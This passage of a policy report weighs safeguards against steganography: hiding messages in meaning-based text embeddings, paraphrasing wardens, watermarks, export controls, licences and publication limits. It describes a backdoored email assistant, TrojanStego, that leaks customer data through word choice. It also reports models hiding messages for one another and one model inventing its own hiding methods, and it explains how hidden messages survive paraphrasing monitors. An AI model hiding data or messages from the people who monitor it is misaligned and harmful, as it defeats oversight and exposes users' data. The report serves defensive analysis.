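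The second method hides the message in the meaning of the text. Both sides share a secret way of dividing all possible embeddings into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. The sender uses a language model to generate the next passage, and regenerates it until its embedding falls into the group for the bit being sent. This takes two or three attempts per bit on average. The receiver computes the embedding of each passage to recover the bits. A paraphrase usually stays in the same group because it means nearly the same thing.

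In tests with 20 texts, each hiding three bits, the receiver recovered every message even after a model paraphrased half of the text. Paraphrasing whole passages caused more errors. In the better version of the method, 91.6% of bits survived when every passage followed the same opening, and 83.8% survived in a long continuous exchange. At 91.6%, an eight-bit message would arrive intact about half the time. Sending each bit three times and taking the majority would raise that to about 85%, but the text would be three times as long.

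The method cost less than one US cent per hidden byte. It runs on an ordinary commercial model because the sender only chooses among finished passages and doesn't work with the word probabilities. Its proof of secrecy assumes that the two groups are equally likely. One version needed 2.82 attempts per bit instead of the expected two. This is a sign that its groups were uneven, which a warden might be able to detect.

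A warden who paraphrases messages can therefore reduce how much a sender hides but cannot stop hidden messages altogether. At one bit per passage, a 256-bit encryption key that would otherwise fit in a short paragraph needs at least 256 passages, and several times as many with error correction. A company that paraphrased its outgoing mail would force a thief to spread the key over a long report or many emails. To destroy the message reliably, the company would have to change the meaning of the mail.

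Better watermarks are also likely to help people hide messages. A signal that survives translation can identify text as written by Claude, and it can also encode a secret message if it is used with several keys.

### Filters that spare lawful marks

A provider can replace a lost watermark by rewriting the text with a model that adds its own, as Claude already does when it translates, but the information about the original model is still lost. If the provider also rewrites letters that people wrote themselves, those letters will be marked as machine-generated.

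The provider could check each text for a watermark and add a new one only if it finds one. It would need access to every company's detector, though, and would still miss marks that earlier editing had weakened. Paraphrasing and then marking text makes most sense when a company's own model wrote it. A second, trusted model could paraphrase and mark each answer before it leaves the company's systems, which would disrupt a leak like TrojanStego's without altering anyone's personal writing. A message encoded in the text's meaning could still get through, and the paraphrase could introduce errors.

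Filtering is safer when it is limited to places where lawful marks and ordinary users lose little. One such place is invisible characters in computer code, which programmers rarely need and which GlassWorm used to hide its code. A filter for ordinary text could allow the invisible characters that Persian and emoji require, but only where they belong. This protects against a known trick with almost no disruption to legitimate use, but senders can instead hide messages in word choice, which is part of all writing.

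Signed metadata also avoids the conflict, because it is separate from the words and pixels that the warden alters. A mail gateway could verify the signature on an incoming picture, re-encode the picture, and attach a new signed note that records the original source and the change. The recipient would then have to trust the gateway as well as the company that signed the original. The method does not work for plain text, and the metadata can carry a hidden message unless the gateway rebuilds it from a fixed set of fields.

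### If every commercial model marked its text

Universal watermarking could also affect people who evade censorship, even if nobody removed anything. The reasoning below uses invented numbers and does not come from a study.

Text that reads like a machine's but has no watermark would be suspicious, though unmarked text alone would not be, because people write without watermarks. Suppose that 300,000 of a million posts come from language models, and 100 of these contain hidden messages that dissidents wrote with unmarked models. Without watermarks, a censor who can recognise machine writing perfectly must examine all 300,000 machine-written posts, and one in 3,000 contains a hidden message. If 97% of the machine-written posts carry marks the censor can check, only 9,000 are left to examine, and one in 90 contains a message. If the censor also mistakes 1% of the 700,000 human posts for machine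 writing, the figure is one in 160.

This depends on the marks surviving editing and translation. If 30% of the machine-written posts lost their marks, the censor would have about 97,000 posts to examine, and only one in 970 would contain a message. Today's weak watermarks therefore give dissidents some cover, which more durable marks would remove.

The censor also needs watermark detectors. Anthropic limits access to its detectors, but a government could demand the keys from companies under its control. It could then require a mark on all machine-written posts and punish anyone whose text lacked one, without having to find a hidden message.

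With open-weight models, people can still produce unmarked text. Schäfer and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own computer can typically switch off a watermark that works during generation. Governments cannot easily recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But unmarked text is easier to single out when few people use such models, so dissidents are safer where students, companies and hobbyists also use them for ordinary purposes.

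A sender may not need an unmarked model. With Perry and colleagues' second method, the sender could choose among passages from a commercial model that watermarks its output. Each passage would probably keep its watermark, and the sequence of passages would carry the message. The text would then pass a check for the required watermark, whether a dissident or a data thief sent it.

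## Which safeguards have been proposed, and would they tell lawful from harmful use?

Researchers who publish new ways of hiding messages know that others may misuse them, and many now add a short ethics statement to their papers. Yugo Murawaki of Kyoto University is an author of five such papers, and their statements treat censorship very differently.

*Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (Ueoka, Murawaki and Kurohashi, 2021) describes a conflict between people who want to censor and people who want to evade detection, and says that "either one or both can be evil", depending on one's values. It describes steganography as useful where encryption is illegal and warns that the technique could carry malicious data, but proposes no safeguard. *Addressing Segmentation Ambiguity in Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Nozaki and Murawaki, 2022) lists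 countering censorship, copyright marking and "just for fun" as intended uses. The only safeguard it proposes is more research on detection.

In their 2025 paper on tokenization, Yan and Murawaki listed countering censorship as an intended use and bypassing it as a harm, without explaining the difference. In April 2026 they mentioned only evading censorship, which they treated as a misuse. In a survey that August, Yan and colleagues mentioned only evading "legal censorship".

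None of the papers explains the change, and their lead authors differ, so it may only reflect who drafted each statement. The change is also weak evidence about the rest of the field. In October 2026, Tailor and colleagues wrote only that steganography can support private communication and undermine oversight.

The three latest Kyoto papers call for regulation, but none names a regulator, a forbidden act or a penalty. The two by Yan and Murawaki also call for monitoring, which could mean a company checking its own outgoing mail or a state checking everyone's mail. The only existing rules the survey discusses are the licence terms of language models, which Yan and colleagues regard as a threat to their research. None of the five papers suggests withholding anything, and the four that present new methods link to their code.

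### Would more detection research help?

These statements most often propose research on detection. The survey seems to give this proposal some support, since it counts 95 papers on modern hiding methods that generate text and 60 on detection, or about three for every two. It also counts 148 hiding methods, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 60 because it includes many older ways of editing text, while the detection methods are all neural networks from about 2019 onwards.

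More seriously, detection lags behind current models. Of those 95 papers, 36 date from 2025 or later, but only five of the 60 detection methods can use large language models. One of the five shows ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asks whether a new sentence hides anything. Another combines a language model with a database of common-sense facts to find logical errors in social media posts.

The tests also use old data. Researchers evaluated 46 of the 60 detection methods on a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 on film reviews from 2011. Yan and colleagues want shared benchmarks and more realistic tests, including human judgements.

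The choice of comparison text can change what a detection test measures. Nozaki and Murawaki trained detectors to separate text generated by GPT-2 from real web text. In English, the detectors were 91.5% accurate when the generated text contained hidden messages and 82.8% accurate when it contained none, so most of their success came from recognising machine writing.

Better benchmarks would help a hospital choose a detector, though a data thief could use them to choose a hiding method. A perfectly secure method leaves no traces in the text, so more research would not help detectors find any. Research on evidence outside the text, such as altered models and suspicious software, therefore looks more useful than another detector tested on old tweets. Even a perfect detector would find a dissident's message as well as a thief's, so lawful use needs some other protection.

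### Four test cases

Four cases help to show what each safeguard would do:

- A dissident uses an open model on a private laptop to hide a report of police violence in an email to a friend abroad. The country's law bans both the report and the software.
- A film studio hides a different mark in each advance copy so that it can trace a leak.
- Malware reads its instructions from an image. In 2018 the security company Trend Micro described malware that looked for commands in memes on a Twitter account. One command told it to take a screenshot of the victim's computer.
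- A company installs a free email assistant that someone has secretly retrained, as in the TrojanStego experiment, to leak customers' data through its choice of words.

From a human-rights point of view, a good safeguard would stop the malware and the altered assistant without interfering with the dissident or the studio, though the dissident's government would want it to stop the dissident too.

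### Export controls

Governments could require a licence to export steganography software, as they do for some encryption. The main international list of dual-use goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common controls and apply them through national law. The list has no separate entry for steganography, but a hiding program that encrypts its payload can fall under the entry for encryption, which covers many products that keep data confidential with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits. The list also covers spread-spectrum equipment that uses cryptography to generate its spreading code.

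The controls exempt most of what is relevant here, including basic scientific research and software that anyone may obtain and pass on. The code for Yan and Murawaki's range-coding method is on a public website, so a licence requirement would do little to limit its spread. The encryption entry also excludes copy protection and digital signatures, so it is unlikely to burden the film studio.

Export controls mainly affect companies that sell communication products and check their customers. People who spread malware do not apply for export licences, and an altered assistant on a download site looks like any other free software. If the companies become too cautious, people in repressive countries may lose access to their products. US sanctions on Iran therefore exempt personal communication software, including anti-censorship tools.

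Controls based on the buyer and the purpose are more promising. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, authorities can require a licence for surveillance equipment that is not on any list if the buyer may use it for internal repression. This could stop a European company from selling a censor a detector for hidden messages but still let it sell the same detector to a hospital. The rule would not affect a state that builds its own equipment.

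### Terms in model licences

A company that publishes an open model can forbid certain uses in the licence. Yan and colleagues cite Meta's Llama licences and OpenRAIL, a family of licences with use restrictions. Some of these terms forbid users to present a model's output as human writing, a deception that Yan and colleagues consider central to hiding messages in text. They call such licences an "unlikely existential threat" to their field and want steganography researchers to join the debate about them.

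They may overstate the threat, because a person can hide a message without making any claim about who wrote the text. A company could label a product description as machine-written and still hide data in it. A dissident who sends machine-written text as a personal email is more likely to break the rule. Meta's terms also forbid illegal uses, so the dissident may violate that clause too.

The company that owns a model can enforce its licence only if it learns of a violation, and a successfully hidden message gives no sign of one. Losing the right to use Llama is also unlikely to deter a data thief who already risks prison. Other models have licences that do not restrict how people use them, including the versions of Mistral and Qwen2 tested alongside Llama 3 in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*.

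According to Yan and colleagues, Jonathan Cui and David Araujo argue in *Rethinking use-restricted open-source licenses for regulating abuse of generative models* (2024) that use-restricted licences conflict with the established principles of open models and are unlikely to govern misuse effectively on their own. They could help in combination with other measures. If a security firm found an altered Llama assistant on a download site, Meta could cite the licence to demand its removal, although the site could also remove it under its own rules against malware.

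Licences mainly burden the people who obey them, since criminals would ignore the terms. A university might abandon a study of hidden messages because its lawyers are unsure what the terms allow.

### Limits on access to hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control than one that publishes it, because it can withhold the next-token probabilities, prevent users from choosing the random numbers, and inspect the data that customers use for retraining. Withholding the probabilities would disable most methods for generating stegotexts, since these require the sender and receiver to have full access to the same model, according to Yan and colleagues. Hosted services also obstruct these methods by accident, because the same model can give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt.

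The simplest way around these limits is to run an open model. Users without one can ask a commercial model to hide the message for them. Tailor and colleagues did this with ordinary prompts, and the receiving models recovered the right message in 4,821 of 7,200 cases, about two thirds, so withholding probabilities does not stop a model from hiding messages. Many of the hiding rules were simple, however, such as spelling out the message with the first letters of the sentences, and a suspicious reader might find it.

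The company can see when a user asks its model to hide a message, because the prompt contains both the secret message and the hiding rule. It could refuse the request or report the user. A dissident who makes such a request also discloses the secret to the company, and a government may be able to compel the company to hand it over. Perry and colleagues' method avoids this by choosing among finished passages, so the secret never has to appear in the prompt.

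Controls on retraining have a similar gap. A company can test a customer's retrained model for leaks before allowing its use, but the creator of an altered assistant can retrain an open model in private. The film studio and the malware in the test cases do not need a hosted language model.

Withholding probabilities also harms authors, who need them to test whether a company trained its model on their marked works. The company could give approved researchers access, but a university would probably get approval more easily than a single author.

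### Laws against the harm

Lawmakers can punish harmful uses of steganography without restricting the technique itself. In the General Electric case, the jury had to decide whether Xiaoqing Zheng had conspired to steal trade secrets, and the legality of hiding files in a picture was irrelevant. US sentencing guidelines also allow longer sentences for theft and fraud by "sophisticated means", which can include elaborate concealment.

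The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, extends this approach to some tools. It requires states to criminalise making or selling a program designed mainly for offences such as breaking into computers, if the maker or seller intends it to be used for one. Authorised security testing is exempt. Under such a rule, supplying Stegoloader to criminals is an offence, but publishing a general program for hiding text in pictures is not. The rule could also cover an assistant altered to steal data, while exempting an experiment like the one by Meier and colleagues.

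This approach separates harmful from harmless uses better than the previous three, but it usually works only after the harm has occurred. The police have to notice the theft, identify the thief, and get cooperation from the country where the thief lives. If data leaks through an assistant's word choices, the victim may never have a reason to call the police.

Whether a safeguard can tell lawful from harmful use also depends on how the state defines harm. If reporting police violence is a crime, a law against harmful messages covers a dissident who reports it, just as a ban on steganography software does. But prosecutors enforcing the ban only need to find the software on the dissident's laptop, while under the law against harmful messages they need evidence of what the dissident wrote. Good encryption can deny them that evidence, though this offers little protection in a court that convicts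 without it.

### Withholding or delaying publication

Researchers can withhold a method, delay its release or publish only part of it. Sun and colleagues argued that publishing their benchmark for hidden data in images would help defenders, but acknowledged that releasing trained hiding models would make attacks easier. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, particularly given their precautions. They had worked offline with existing data, put only harmless messages in the pictures they uploaded to social media, and deleted the pictures afterwards. These precautions made the experiment safer, but they do not limit what other people do with the released models.

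The usual argument for open publication is that defenders need to know the methods and that each paper adds little to what attackers can already do.

There is good evidence that defenders need to know the methods used to hide data in images. The detectors that Sun and colleagues tested often failed on methods missing from their training data. With examples of a method, the researchers could train a strong detector in about half an hour.

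This premise is weaker for text, because provably secure methods do not depend on keeping the method secret. In its developers' tests of the list-decoding method, a detector trained on the output had F1 scores between 50% and 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Although publishing such a method does not enable anyone to detect it, others can then look for mistakes in the proof or the software. Wenzhao Cao, Yaofei Wang and Donghui Hu, in *Breaking the "Provable Security"* (2026), looked for traces that limited numerical precision leaves in supposedly secure stegotexts.

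Openness also helps senders correct mistakes. Ueoka and colleagues were the first to point out the token-splitting problem. A year later, Nozaki and Murawaki published a remedy that eliminated the errors and reduced capacity by less than 10%. That is a substantial improvement for someone who has only one chance to send a password.

Many papers do add little on their own, but many small improvements can add up. Yan and Murawaki's range coding raised the share of GPT-2's entropy in use from 96.8% to almost 100%, so a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 43 tokens instead of 45. By comparison, a leading synonym-swapping method in 2014 hid about two bits per sentence, so the same key would have taken 128 sentences.

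Part of that gain depends on using a model with very unpredictable output. With Llama 3, the list-decoding method hid only 0.67 bits per token, so the key would need about 380 tokens, or roughly 285 English words. It would still fit in an ordinary email instead of requiring a document of 128 sentences. A journal that judges each paper separately could reasonably approve every improvement without considering their combined effect.

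Delaying publication makes most sense when somebody can use the time to fix a flaw. Johann Rehberger reported the Copilot leak to Microsoft before describing it publicly, which gave Microsoft time to change Copilot. Delaying publication of a new text method would mainly postpone its use, because nobody can stop word choices in ordinary English from carrying information.

Social media platforms, by contrast, can change how they process pictures. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten pictures with hidden images to each of three platforms. The hidden images survived on X and Instagram, but Facebook's compression destroyed them. Sun and colleagues describe how an attacker could compare uploaded and downloaded pictures, work out how a platform compresses them, and train a hiding model to survive it. They propose that platforms should vary their compression unpredictably. Telling the platforms about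 such an attack before publishing it would give them time to respond.

Researchers could also publish a description and sample pictures but give the trained hiding models only to people who build detectors. Withholding the models would inconvenience a casual attacker, because the strongest image-hiding model in the benchmark took 153 hours to train. It would hardly hinder an intelligence service, and it would exclude independent researchers without the right contacts.

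Attackers may not need the latest paper either. The malware that read memes needed only a simple way to hide a command, and Claude Fable has invented its own hiding methods. Dissidents have more to lose from secrecy, because a tool that only a small group has examined may contain a mistake that sends its user to prison.

### How the safeguards treat the four cases

Companies can also check the computers and models they own. They can block unknown loaders, install models only from trusted sources, examine a model's activations, and limit what data an email assistant can read. The table lists these measures as "Checks by the owner", along with the safeguards from earlier sections.

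| Safeguard | Dissident | Film studio | Malware using images | Altered assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning messages | Risks exposure if the method leaves traces | Little effect, apart from possible alarms | Finds mainly known methods | Finds only leaks that leave traces |
| Altering content in transit | Destroys fragile messages | A robust mark should survive | Destroys simple payloads | Disrupts fragile leaks |
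| Bans on hiding tools | Makes the software itself a crime | Needs an exemption | Criminals ignore them | Criminals ignore them |
| Mandatory AI watermarks | May make unmarked text stand out | No effect | No effect | A leak can exist alongside the mark |
| Export controls | May limit commercial tools, but not free code | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Licence terms | Possible breach, with little chance of enforcement | No effect | No effect | May help to remove the model from download sites |
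| Limits on hosted models | Encourage the use of open models | No effect | No effect | Miss open models retrained in private |
| Laws against the harm | Apply if the state calls the message harmful | No effect | Punish the attacker if caught | Punish the attacker if caught |
| Withholding methods | Denies access to well-tested tools | Little effect | Little effect, as old methods work | May delay better attacks |
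| Checks by the owner | No effect on a private laptop | No effect | Can block the loader | May reveal the alteration or limit the leak |

Checks by a computer's owner separate these four cases best because they do not depend on the hidden message. The company can block malware and altered assistants on its own computers, but it has no access to the dissident's laptop. However, a company can still overlook a loader or trust the wrong model, and many small businesses lack the skilled staff these checks require.

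The owner of the computer is not always in the right, however. Suppose an employee finds evidence that a company has concealed deaths caused by one of its products, and hides the files in a holiday photograph to send to a journalist. The employee is using the company's computer against the company's wishes, as Zheng did. A check that stops the theft of turbine designs would also stop this message. Whistleblower protection laws may help the employee afterwards, but they do not get the files to the journalist.
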